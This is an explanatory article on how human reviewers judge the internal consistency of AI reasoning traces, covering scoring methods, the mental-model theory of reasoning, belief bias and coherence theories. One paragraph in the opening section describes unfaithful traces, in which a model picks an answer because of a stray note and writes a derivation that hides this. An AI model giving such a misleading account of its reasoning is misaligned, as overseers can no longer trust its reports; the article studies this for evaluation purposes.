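# How people judge whether an AI system's reasoning is internally consistent

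## What internal consistency is, and what a reviewer of AI reasoning is asked to judge

A set of assertions is internally consistent if all of them can be true together in at least one possible situation. Logicians call such a set satisfiable. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write out intermediate steps before or alongside their answers, and this text is called a reasoning trace. A reviewer checks whether the steps are consistent with one another, often without an answer key. Psychologists have studied judgements of consistency for more than two decades, mostly with untrained volunteers and puzzles a few sentences long. An expert reviewer, trained in the subject of the reasoning, may face a far longer argument, and it isn't obvious that the puzzle results apply there. Judging consistency is difficult partly because it is easy to confuse with other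 virtues of an argument.

### Consistency and the properties people mistake for it

Inconsistency is easiest to see between two statements. If an AI system writes that a patient takes no regular medication, and later writes that her daily warfarin (a blood thinner) explains the bleeding, the two statements cannot both be true.

Coherence is looser than consistency. Assertions cohere to the degree that they support and fit one another, whereas a set of assertions is either consistent or it isn't. Suppose a model explains a server fault by saying that the 3 p.m. update introduced a memory leak, the leak slowed the server, and customers were complaining about the resulting slowness by 2 p.m. The explanation reads as a connected story, but it could not have happened because the complaints came before the update that supposedly caused them. A list of unrelated facts about the server and the office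 furniture is consistent but has almost no coherence.

Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, use "coherence" more narrowly, to mean that earlier steps supply a step's preconditions. A step that says to add 42 to 16 is not coherent if no earlier step shows where the 42 came from. This kind of gap is an omission, a missing premise or step that the conclusion needs. They call judgements of coherence inherently subjective, and cite two research teams that disagreed over whether an explanation needed to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

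An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, a definition that Johnson-Laird (2024), in *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them*, takes from logic. Suppose a model reasons that if the disk is full, the backup fails, that the backup failed, and that the disk is therefore full. These three assertions are consistent because they can all be true together, but the inference is invalid because a network fault could also have stopped the backup. An inference is valid exactly when its premises cannot all be true together with the denial of its conclusion, so anyone who could test consistency perfectly could also test validity. Researchers who evaluate AI traces often use "valid" more broadly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct and the steps are consistent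 with each other and with the final conclusion.

Internal consistency is also different from truth. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists look for errors in AI solutions to hard physics questions. Their guidelines include an example in which the problem states that a body falls from height R, but the model writes 2R in step 2 and uses 2R from then on. This part of the solution is wrong but consistent on its own. It becomes inconsistent when read together with the problem statement, so a reviewer's verdict can depend on which assertions they count as part of the argument.

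A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. Suppose a model picks option C because a stray note in its input names C, and then writes a clean derivation of C without mentioning the note. The derivation may be consistent, valid and true, but it is unfaithful. Researchers have found real traces that are unfaithful, and a reviewer who only reads the text can't be sure whether a trace is faithful. Nwadike and colleagues describe a test that alters a step that ought to affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. They add that a faithful trace can still be incorrect.

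Two papers that report on "faithfulness" may have measured quite different things. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the term's most common meaning in the research literature is logical consistency between the generated text and the question or earlier steps.

### Three assertions, no bad pair

Take the assertions "A or B", "not A" and "not B". In an AI system's diagnosis of an outage, A might be "the database failed" and B "the network failed". At step 4 the model concludes that one or the other failed, at step 9 it clears the database, and at step 15 it clears the network. There are four possible situations:

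| Database failed (A) | Network failed (B) | A or B | not A | not B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | false | false |
| yes | no | true | false | true |
| no | yes | true | true | false |
| no | no | false | true | true |

Every pair of assertions has a row of the truth table in which both are true. "A or B" and "not A" are both true in the third row, "A or B" and "not B" in the second, and "not A" and "not B" in the last. But no row makes all three true. A reviewer who compares steps two at a time will therefore find no contradiction in this diagnosis, whether they compare only neighbouring steps or every pair.

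*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that there are ever larger sets of claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. Checking every pair can therefore miss a conflict, and it is also a lot of work, since 30 claims make 435 pairs and 100 claims make 4,950. Reading a document in sections and approving each one can also miss a conflict, because the conflict may involve one claim from the first half and two from the second.

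One of their constructions shows how hard an inconsistency can be to find. A small version makes three claims about sensors that each read either on or off: sensors 1 and 2 give the same reading, sensors 2 and 3 give the same reading, and sensors 3 and 1 give different readings. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. In a loop of fifty sensors, the claims are consistent only if the number of "different" links is even, so changing any single link reverses the verdict, and no small group of claims contains the conflict. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives a similar engineering example. Three AI agents record the length of one beam in metres, millimetres and inches, and one conversion divides by 25 instead of 25.4. That factor looks plausible on its own, but one metre converted through all three units and back becomes 1.016 metres.

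### Why nobody can check everything

The table above has four rows because it covers two propositions. Each further independent proposition doubles the number of rows. With 100 propositions, as Johnson-Laird points out, there are 2^100 cases, a number more than 30 digits long. A computer that tested a billion cases a second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Listing cases is the crudest method, but no known method is efficient on every set of assertions. Whether one exists is a form of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of a Sudoku, which may be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check once completed. When they wrote in late November 2026, no one had publicly settled the problem,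 and most computer scientists believed that no general shortcut exists. Even a proof that one exists might not provide a method fast enough to use.

As with the Sudoku, an answer about consistency is much easier to check than to find. If somebody describes a situation in which every assertion holds, the set is consistent. If somebody points to three assertions that conflict, a second person can quickly confirm it. But a reviewer who has searched for a while and found no conflict has not shown that there is none.

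This result concerns the worst case. Many real traces are easy to check, and computer programs can check many large sets of formulas in reasonable time once someone has translated the prose into formulas. But no reviewer works through all the combinations behind a long argument, so people must use a shortcut to judge one. According to the mental-model theory, for instance, they try to imagine a single situation that fits all the assertions. Any shortcut will fail on some sets of assertions, and theories of this judgement differ largely over which ones.

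### What reviewers read, and what researchers ask them

The task comes in several forms, and consistency matters more in some than in others. A reasoning trace often contains dead ends, where the model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and drops it. An abandoned assumption does not contradict what replaces it, so the reviewer has to keep track of which assertions still stand. Yeadon and colleagues found in a pilot study that how to treat such exploration was the largest single source of disagreement their annotators raised in discussion.

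A proof is held to a stricter standard, because each line must follow from what precedes it and a single gap can invalidate the whole proof. Reviewers now get AI-written proofs of major results. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes two that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November 2026. Both prove VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The two papers give different lower bounds on the size of the same kind of circuit, but the bounds are consistent, since any circuit that must exceed the larger bound also exceeds the smaller.

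A clinical justification, such as a recommended drug with the reasons for it, is seldom meant as a proof. It leaves out premises that any doctor would supply, and the reviewer mostly judges whether the reasons fit each other and the patient's record. A reviewer may also have to judge consistency across several answers from one system. A chatbot might state a maximum dose in one reply and recommend a higher one in another, and since the replies don't form a sequence, the reviewer must first think to compare them.

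Whatever the material, researchers ask up to three questions: whether there is a flaw, where it is, and whether it matters. Even the simplest question, whether there is a flaw, tends to cover more than consistency. In *ROSCOE* (2022), a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning, expert annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each step, including separate questions about missing information, arithmetic, and general knowledge of the world. The question about logic covered both conclusions that contradict earlier clauses and conclusions without enough support, so a "yes" could mean either inconsistency or weak support. Yeadon and colleagues count as an error any false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own previous reasoning. Only the last of these clearly concerns internal consistency. They do not count an omitted derivation as an error.

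Reviewers are usually asked to locate an error by finding the first mistake. The annotators in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), who had no expertise in the subject, went through each trace step by step and stopped at the first step they judged incorrect. This is harder to apply to an inconsistency, because the step where the conflict appears may not be the first false step. In the outage example, the conflict appears at step 15, when the model rules out the network. But removing any one of the three assertions would restore consistency, and if the database did fail, the first false step is step 9. A careful reader can detect the conflict from the text alone, but needs knowledge of the outage to say which assertion is wrong. This is one place where an expert reviewer should have an advantage that tests with logic puzzles would not show.

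Judging whether a flaw matters is harder still. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 AI solutions to 79 physics questions and found 24 that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. In eight of these, the model had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch. In seven, the error concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that happened not to change the answer. Only two had a real gap in the argument. One of those questions asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer was still right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had annotators judge importance directly, by picking the critical error among all the steps of failed runs in which an AI agent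 had carried out a long task.

### Scoring the judgement

To score a reviewer, researchers need to know where the flaws are, so some insert flaws at known places, called planted errors. Yeadon and colleagues argue that planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models actually make, and they used naturally occurring errors instead. This meant that their answer key had to rely on judgement. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author resolved the disagreements. The physicists and the AI models agreed on whether a trace contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one in 51.4% of cases, compared with about 15% by chance. In such a study, a reviewer may therefore sometimes be marked wrong because of an error in the answer key.

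Detection, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of flawed traces that the reviewer flags. A false alarm is a report of an error in reasoning that contains none, and specificity is the share of sound traces that the reviewer passes. Neither detection nor specificity means much alone. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight AI models the reviewer's job, and one model caught 97.2% of the flawed traces but passed only 7.8% of the sound ones, because it flagged nearly everything. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two figures, was 0.525, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

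The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 traces, 20 of them flawed, and flags 15 of the flawed traces and 16 of the sound ones. The reviewer's balanced accuracy is a respectable 0.775, but more than half of the flags (16 of 31) are false alarms.

Localisation is the share of flawed traces for which the reviewer names the right step, and it is much lower than detection. When they worked without the correct answer, the eight AI reviewers averaged 0.619 on detection and 0.261 on localisation. Some researchers also accept a step next to the right one, which makes lucky guesses more likely to count. In this study, the looser rule raised the score expected from picking steps at random by more than it raised the actual score.

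Inter-rater agreement is how often independent reviewers reach the same judgement. Raw percentages can be misleadingly high because some agreement happens by chance. If two reviewers each mark 90% of texts "coherent" at random, they will agree about 82% of the time. The usual correction is a coefficient such as Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa, calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in a similar way.

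In the physics pilot, six annotators scored the same 18 traces. Their raw pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a trace contained an error and 0.434 on the exact step. They also rated coherence, but 92.2% of those ratings had the same value, so Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question as nearly uninformative. Other studies report higher figures, but for selected cases. The annotators in *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test built from AI reasoning about sound recordings, agreed on the position of errors more than 95% of the time in traces where two AI models had already agreed with each other. *TRAJDEBUG* reports a kappa of 0.674 for the critical step on its longer, more code-heavy runs, after excluding every run on which fewer than two of the three annotators chose the same step.

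## The mental-model theory: looking for one situation in which every assertion holds

The idea that people judge consistency by imagining a single situation comes from a broader account of reasoning, the mental-model theory. Philip Johnson-Laird, a psychologist at Princeton, has developed the theory with many collaborators for more than forty years, at first to explain how people understand and draw conclusions from what they read. In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto apply it to consistency by also assuming that people search for a possibility in which all the assertions are true, and answer "inconsistent" if they don't find one.

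A mental model represents one such possibility and shares its structure. A model of Pat owning three cars has one token (a mental stand-in) for Pat, three for the cars, and a relation of ownership between them.

### From the first assertion to a verdict

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Understand the first assertion and build the simplest model of it, the preferred model.
2. Update the model with each new assertion.
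3. If every assertion holds in the model, answer "consistent".
4. If one of them fails, alter the model and look for an alternative in which they all hold.
5. If the search turns up nothing, answer "inconsistent".

Suppose somebody has to decide whether these three assertions can all be true:

- Some actors are waiters.
- Some waiters are singers.
- None of the actors are singers.

On reading the first assertion, people imagine a person who is both an actor and a waiter. For the second to hold, there must be waiters who sing, and the easiest way to add them is to make the waiter already in the model a singer too. Reusing the same person keeps the model small, which reduces the load on working memory, the limited store for what someone is currently thinking about. The preferred model now contains one kind of person, an actor who waits tables and sings.

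If the third assertion had been "Some actors are singers", it would have held in this model and the answer would have been a quick yes. "None of the actors are singers" fails in it. Some people stop there and answer that the assertions conflict. They are wrong, as they would find if they split the actor-waiter-singer into two people:

| Model | Person | Actor | Waiter | Singer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
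| Preferred | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternative | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Alternative | 2 | no | yes | yes |

In the alternative model an actor waits tables, a waiter sings and no actor sings, so the assertions are consistent.

The assumption that the waiters who act are the same waiters who sing came from the preferred mental model, not from the assertions. To undo it, people have to remember what the assertions meant as well as the mental model they built from them, and the theory assumes that they remember both. This is hard in a long reasoning trace. A reviewer who remembers only the mental model by step 40 can't tell which of its features the AI system stated and which they filled in themselves.

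The same procedure covers "or" and "if". In the outage diagnosis, the AI system concludes at step 4 that the database or the network failed, then rules out the database at step 9 and the network at step 15. A reviewer might start by imagining that the database failed, drop that at step 9, go back and imagine that the network failed, and drop that at step 15. The search ends only once the reviewer has also rejected the possibility that both failed, which is inconsistent with step 9.

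Because the preferred model depends on the wording, two versions of one problem can differ in difficulty. Johnson-Laird and colleagues compare two descriptions of a table, each followed by the assertion that there is a cherry but no apple:

- If there is no apple, there is a banana. If there is a banana, there is a cherry.
- There is an apple or a banana. There is no banana, or there is a cherry.

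In textbook logic the two versions are equivalent. But readers of the "if" version first think of a banana and a cherry without an apple, which fits the last assertion immediately. Readers of the "or" version first think of an apple, which the last assertion rules out, so they have to start again from the banana. If the theory is right, a reviewer's accuracy depends partly on how the AI system phrases its steps.

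### How far the search has to go

The theory allows three operations: splitting a person in two, adding something new (a person, or a property of an existing person), and moving a property from one kind of person to another. People used the same operations when researchers had them reason with cut-out shapes.

All of these consist of inserting and deleting tokens, so researchers can measure a search by its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one model into another. The measure comes from work on strings of symbols, where "cat" is one insertion away from "cart". Splitting the actor-waiter-singer into two people takes three edits, because it deletes "singer" from the original person and inserts "waiter" and "singer" to make the second.

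Other alternative models are closer to the preferred one. Suppose that none of the actors are waiters and all of the waiters are singers. The preferred model might contain two actors who are neither waiters nor singers, and a waiter who sings. If the third assertion is "None of the actors are singers", the model needs no edits. "Some actors are singers" needs one edit, to make one of the actors a singer, and "All actors are singers" needs two. These numbers depend on how many people the model contains, so edit distance can rank puzzles with the same pattern but doesn't give an absolute measure of difficulty.

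The theory's predictions about errors and response times follow from this search. People should be quickest and most accurate on consistent sets that fit the preferred model. When a set doesn't fit, errors should increase with edit distance. The task should also be easier when the assertions rule out few possibilities. For example, three properties, each present or absent, define eight kinds of person. "Some actors are not waiters" rules out none of the eight, so many models satisfy it. "None of the actors are waiters" rules out two, and adding "All waiters are singers" rules out a third, so fewer models satisfy both assertions.

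However, Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and colleagues found in *Illusions in reasoning about consistency* that the task gets harder as the number of possibilities compatible with the assertions increases. The two predictions are compatible because several kinds of person can appear together in one model, while each possibility needs a model of its own, and people have to keep track of all these models.

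People should also be faster to judge a set of assertions consistent than inconsistent, because one successful model is enough to show consistency, while they can conclude that the set is inconsistent only after the search fails. If a reviewer's models are accurate, giving up early can lead only to a false alarm, in which the reviewer rejects a consistent set.

### Leaving out what is false

People also accept inconsistent sets of assertions. The theory explains this by the principle of truth, which is that people represent what is true according to an assertion and leave out what is false. For example, in "There is a king in the hand or else there is an ace", "or else" means that exactly one of the two clauses is true.

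| Possibility | What people represent | The full possibility |
|---|---|---|
| The first part is true | king | king, no ace |
| The second part is true | ace | ace, no king |

People represent negation when it is part of what is true. If an assertion says that there is no king, a model of its truth includes the king's absence. But when one part of an assertion is true and another is false, people leave out that the second is false. According to the theory, they make a "mental footnote" about it but soon forget it.

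The omission is usually harmless. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, recall how the exceptions came to light. A computer program based on the theory drew conclusions that looked like the result of a bug, but the mistake turned out to be the programmer's own. Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg (1997), in *How to Make the Impossible Seem Possible*, turned such cases into problems about hands of cards. In a version that Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird (2000), in *Illusions in modal reasoning*, discuss, exactly one of these assertions is true:

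- The hand contains a king or an ace, or both.
- The hand contains a queen or an ace, or both.
- The hand contains a jack or a ten, or both.

Almost everyone says that the hand could contain an ace. When they think about the first assertion, they imagine a king, an ace, or both. For the second, they imagine a queen, an ace, or both. An ace appears in four of these six models, so it seems possible.

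But an ace would make the first two assertions true together, and only one of the three is true. If the first is true, the second must be false, so the hand has no queen and no ace, which leaves the king. By the same reasoning, if the second is true, the hand has a queen but no king or ace. If the third is true, the hand has a jack, a ten or both, and none of the other cards. None of these five possible hands has an ace. Asking whether an ace is possible amounts to asking whether "There is an ace" is consistent with the description, so the popular answer is an illusion of consistency.

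A trace could mislead a reviewer in the same way. Suppose an AI system establishes that exactly one of three engineers is right about an outage. The first blames the cache or the database (or both), the second the network or the database, and the third the disk or the power supply. The system then concludes that the database failed. A reviewer who checks this conclusion against each engineer's account separately will find that it fits the first and the second. Each match looks like support, but together they refute the conclusion, because only one engineer can be right.

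Just two assertions can produce an illusion. In an example from Johnson-Laird and colleagues, the first assertion is that a tray is portable, or else it is not both beautiful and heavy. The second is that the tray is portable and not beautiful. People picture a portable tray, see no conflict and accept the pair. But the assertions are inconsistent, because exactly one part of the first must be true. If the tray is portable, the other part is false, so the tray is both beautiful and heavy, which contradicts the second assertion. If the tray is not portable, the second assertion is false. When the second assertion is instead "The tray is neither beautiful nor heavy", the same shortcut gives the correct answer, "consistent". People can therefore get some problems right without keeping track of what is false.

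People can do better with effort. Johnson-Laird, Byrne and Khemlani (2024), in *Models of Possibilities Instead of Logic as the Basis of Human Reasoning*, distinguish intuitive models, which omit what is false, from deliberative models, which can include it but need working memory. Johnson-Laird, in *A proof of the consistency of the mental model theory*, describes how people who deliberate combine two sets of models by pairing each model in one set with each model in the other and discarding any pair that contradicts itself.

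In the loop of three sensors, the first assertion is that sensors 1 and 2 give the same reading, so both are on or both are off. The second is that 2 and 3 give the same reading, which leaves two models, one with all three on and one with all three off. The third, that 3 and 1 differ, is false in both models, so the set is inconsistent.

On this account, the order of the claims can matter more than their number. In a loop of fifty sensors, a reader who takes the links in order never needs more than two models at a time. But if every other link comes first, no two of those links share a sensor, so the number of models doubles with each one and reaches 2^25, or about 33 million, before the remaining links start to eliminate any. Johnson-Laird says deliberation should be free of error in ideal circumstances, but no reviewer can keep 33 million models in mind. A reminder may be enough on small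 problems, since Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird found fewer illusions when they told people to check their conclusions against the rule that only one assertion was true.

### The rival: proving that one assertion is false

Formal-rule theories, also known as mental logic, hold that people reason by applying rules to the form of sentences, regardless of content. One such rule derives "B" from "If A then B" and "A". Lance Rips and Martin Braine, among other psychologists, built theories of this kind. The theories explain how people get from premises to a conclusion, but psychologists could adapt them to judgments of consistency because the two tasks are closely related in logic. A person would choose one assertion and try to prove its negation from the rest. The set is inconsistent if the proof succeeds and consistent otherwise.

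This method works well on the outage diagnosis. If a person chooses "The network did not fail", its negation, "The network failed", follows in one step from "The database or the network failed" and "The database did not fail", so the set is inconsistent. The model search had to go through three possibilities to reach the same conclusion. The example about actors is harder. The negation of "None of the actors are singers" is "Some actors are singers", which does not follow from the other two assertions, but a person who fails to find a proof still has to decide that there isn't one.

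Model theorists raise several objections to the idea that people judge consistency by searching for proofs. People are bad at forming negations, and many think that the negation of "Some actors are waiters" is "Some actors are not waiters", although both can be true. If people did search for proofs, they should also be faster on inconsistent sets, because one proof is enough to show inconsistency, whereas a verdict of "consistent" requires a search through all possible proofs. The model theory predicts the reverse, and experiments with "if" and "or" have favoured that prediction.

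Illusions are the main evidence for the mental-model theory. Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg argue that a theory whose rules yield only valid conclusions can't explain why nearly everyone draws the same invalid one. When Rips ran his own program on an illusory problem, it gave neither the correct answer nor the common wrong answer. A rule theorist could add faulty rules, but Johnson-Laird and Ragni reply that these would conflict with the valid rules and lead to chaos. They also point to a simple inference about what is possible that takes some 40 steps to prove in a standard logic. This argument is weaker, because a psychological theory could include a rule that shortens the proof.

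The rule theorists never proposed this procedure. Model theorists constructed it for them, so its failure does little to weaken the claim that people use rules to draw conclusions. The rule theorists had their own evidence for that claim. *Propositional reasoning by mental models* (1994) describes two experiments in which people did not commit fallacies that the model theory predicts and mental logic doesn't. They also routinely made valid inferences that should have been too difficult if they were keeping track of models. The article appeared three years before the card problems, so it does not address them. But its second finding is relevant to reviewers, who often follow a derivation line by line and may find that easier than the number of models would suggest.

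Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas offer another possible explanation of the illusions, which is that people treat a premise such as "A or B" as a question and take the next premise as its answer. In one illusion, the first premise is that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. The second premise is that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is looking at the TV. This doesn't follow, because the part about Mark could be true and the part about Jane false, if she is kneeling but not looking at the TV. A reader might fail to consider what could be false, as the principle of truth implies, or might take "Jane is kneeling" as the answer to "Jane or Mark?". Both lead to the same error, so the illusions are better evidence against the theory that people reason only by valid rules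 than for the principle of truth.

### What "or" and "if" mean

An illusion is only an error if the participants and the researchers understand the sentences in the same way. The illusions persisted when researchers replaced "or else" with "Only one of the following assertions is true", which suggests that they don't arise just because people take "or else" to allow both parts to be true. The complexity of the premises doesn't seem to explain the illusions either. When Johnson-Laird and Goldvarg asked different questions about the same premises, people did well on the questions they could answer correctly even if they neglected falsity.

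In the revised mental-model theory, "A or B, or both" means that A alone is possible, B alone is possible, and both together are possible. Oaksford, Over and Cruz (2018), in *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities*, argue that the revision has little justification, leads to logical absurdities and has not been proved consistent. They propose that people call something possible when nothing they know rules it out, an account that would also work with the older theory.

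Taken strictly, the new meaning would make some compatible claims inconsistent. For example, "The database or the network failed" would conflict with a later proof that the database could not have failed. Johnson-Laird and colleagues avoid this by treating each possibility as a default that later knowledge can remove, so long as at least one remains. Johnson-Laird has now answered part of the complaint about consistency with a proof. The proof covers deliberation but not intuition, which errs by design, and it leaves out how knowledge affects meaning.

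The dispute over "if" goes back further. Evans, Over and Handley (2005), in *Suppositions, extensionality, and conditionals*, criticised the theory's earlier account, which accepted every inference that is valid for the "if" of textbook logic. That "if" is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so "You will not become a chain smoker" implies "If you become a chain smoker, your health will improve". Over and Evans, in *Human Reasoning*, favour the view that the probability of "if p then q" is the probability of q given p, and report that experiments have confirmed this for many conditionals. Johnson-Laird and Ragni now accept this equation too, but derive it from models.

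The correct answer can depend on how "if" is read. Suppose a trace contains both "If the disk is full, the backup fails" and "If the disk is full, the backup succeeds". In textbook logic these are consistent, since both are true whenever the disk is not full. On the probabilistic reading, they can't both be likely. In the revised model theory, the second is how one would deny the first. Most reviewers would surely object to the pair, and they would be wrong according to an answer key based on textbook logic.

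Some of the illusions depend on the same choice. The University at Buffalo's *Introduction to Cognitive Science* analyses a problem in which exactly one of two assertions about a hand of cards is true: "If there is a jack, there is a king" and "If there is no jack, there is a king". The hand does contain a jack. By a truth table there can't be a king, because one of the conditionals is false and each is false only in a hand without a king. But if denying "if A then B" means asserting "if A then not B", as the revised model theory has it, the hand may or may not contain a king. People are then right to think that a jack and a king are possible together, but still wrong to conclude that there must be a king. The card problem with the ace is safer evidence for the theory because it uses only "or".

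Knowledge also affects meaning. "He likes gin and he likes tonic, but he doesn't like gin and tonic" looks like a contradiction in form, yet readers see at once that it can be true. Given "Miguel is at the beach or he is at home", they don't consider the possibility that he is in both places. On this account, an expert reviewer should be able to eliminate models that a layperson would accept, and to find a consistent reading where a layperson sees a conflict. But Johnson-Laird and Ragni write that how a sentence triggers the relevant knowledge "calls for a major research project", and their program only looks for words that the sentence shares with a store of facts. The theory therefore can't yet predict which of an expert's facts will come to mind at a given step of a trace.

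## Heuristic and coherence theories: judging by ease, plausibility and fit

According to the mental-model theory, people judge whether a set of assertions is consistent by looking for a situation in which all of them hold, and they misjudge it when this search goes wrong. Other theories hold that people often skip the search. Instead, they use a heuristic, a quick rule that replaces a hard question with an easier one, such as whether the conclusion is believable or whether the text reads smoothly. Or they judge coherence, which is how well the assertions fit together. Most of the evidence for these theories comes from studies that asked about something other than consistency, such as whether a conclusion followed or how much people liked it.

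### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions are believable and reject those whose conclusions are not, whatever their logic. In the classic experiment, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students four short passages on topics such as police dogs and smoking. Each passage contained a syllogism, which is an argument about three categories, with two premises and a conclusion. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed.

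One invalid argument had the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It concluded that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is true in real life, but it doesn't follow. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, and cheap cigarettes were not addictive, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. The students accepted the conclusions at these rates:

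| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, validity made no difference. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, gave less extreme results. Students accepted about two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 13% and 6%, respectively, of those with unbelievable ones. In the last experiment the instructions stressed that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, so they are unlikely to have just misunderstood the task.

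Plausibility apparently sways even people who look at the argument. This counts against selective scrutiny, a common explanation in which people accept a conclusion they agree with and examine the argument only if the conclusion looks wrong. If that explanation were right, a reviewer who agrees with an AI system's answer would read the steps less carefully. Evans and colleagues considered it, but their data did not favour it. Among students asked to think aloud, the share who mentioned only the conclusion was 43% when the conclusion was believable and 38% when it was unbelievable, a much smaller drop than selective scrutiny predicts. Even students who started from the premises accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

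Later studies also suggest that people notice, at least sometimes, when logic and belief conflict. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues, based on how long people inspect each part of a problem, that they process logic and belief in parallel and then need time to resolve the conflict.

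Another explanation is that people misunderstand logical necessity. The premises about cigarettes neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, and people may feel free to accept a believable claim that the premises allow. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this "misinterpreted necessity" and contrast it with selective scrutiny. If they are right, some students who were asked about validity judged consistency instead, and judged it correctly. Belief must still have played a part, because students rejected nearly all the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, which were just as consistent.

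Every argument in the experiment was internally consistent, so the results can't show that people overlook a contradiction when they like an argument's conclusion. That is a reasonable guess about reviewers, but it needs to be tested separately.

### Processing fluency

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading or understanding something. According to fluency accounts, readers take this ease as a sign that a text is sound. This would be a poor way to check AI reasoning, since a language model can write a bad argument in smooth prose. If these accounts are right, a confident tone should also make readers more likely to accept an argument.

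Ease would be a better guide to consistency if consistent arguments were easier to read. In *Logic feels so good-I like it!*, Morsanyi and Handley had people read syllogisms and rate how much they liked each conclusion by clicking on a smiling or a sad face. People liked valid conclusions more than invalid ones. Morsanyi and Handley proposed that valid conclusions are easier to process and that this ease feels pleasant. If they are right, people have some sense of whether a conclusion follows without working it out, and a reviewer's vague feeling that a step is off would be worth taking seriously.

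Klauer and Singmann objected that some conclusions with more likable content appeared only in valid syllogisms. According to the entry on *Logic feels so good—I like it!* in FORRT's public record of replications, they repeated the work in 2013 and did not find the effect of validity on liking, but in two of three experiments people again preferred believable conclusions. Singmann, Klauer and Kellen, in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, add that most theories of syllogistic reasoning do not allow for an intuitive sense of whether a difficult syllogism is valid.

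The idea has support beyond that one disputed study. In *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues had participants rate sentences for liking or physical brightness, without asking them to reason. Participants judged sentences to be more likable and brighter when they followed logically from the preceding ones, though they had no obvious reason to use logic deliberately to judge brightness.

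But people may be responding to something that tends to accompany validity. *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (2022) compared valid arguments with "pseudovalid" ones, which look valid but are not, such as inferring a full disk from a failed backup. In all three experiments, pseudovalidity interfered as much as real validity did with people's judgements of whether a conclusion was believable. So the intuition seems to respond to the pattern of the sentences. A reviewer who relied on it would catch a step that breaks a familiar pattern but would miss a fallacy that looks like a valid argument.

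Even if logic affects how easy reasoning is to process, that ease may not affect whether people judge the reasoning consistent. To test whether it does, researchers would need to keep the assertions the same and change only how hard they are to read.

### Explanatory coherence: a small network

Coherence theories are about how assertions bear on one another, whereas belief bias and fluency can operate on a single sentence. One such theory is the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997) sets out in seven principles. Two propositions cohere if one helps to explain the other or if they jointly explain a third, and the link is weaker when an explanation needs many assumptions. Analogous explanations also support each other. Two propositions "incohere" if they contradict each other or compete to explain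 the same thing. Observations have some credibility of their own. Whether to accept a proposition depends on how it coheres with all the rest. Coherence is also symmetrical, so a conclusion supports its premises just as they support it.

Incoherence in this sense is broader than inconsistency. Thagard notes that scientists generally treat a meteorite and a fall in sea level as rival explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs, even though both could have contributed.

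Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, state the theory as a precise problem. A person must accept or reject each proposition. A supporting link between two propositions is satisfied if the person accepts both or rejects both, and a conflicting link is satisfied if the person accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent set of choices satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

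One of their examples has two hypotheses and two observations to explain. In an outage, the hypotheses might be that the network failed and that the database failed, and the observations that the phones went dead and that the website stopped loading. A network failure would explain both observations, but a database failure would explain only the website. Each of these three explanations is represented by a supporting link, and a conflicting link connects the two hypotheses. Each observation also has a supporting link to a unit that is always on, which represents the credibility of observations.

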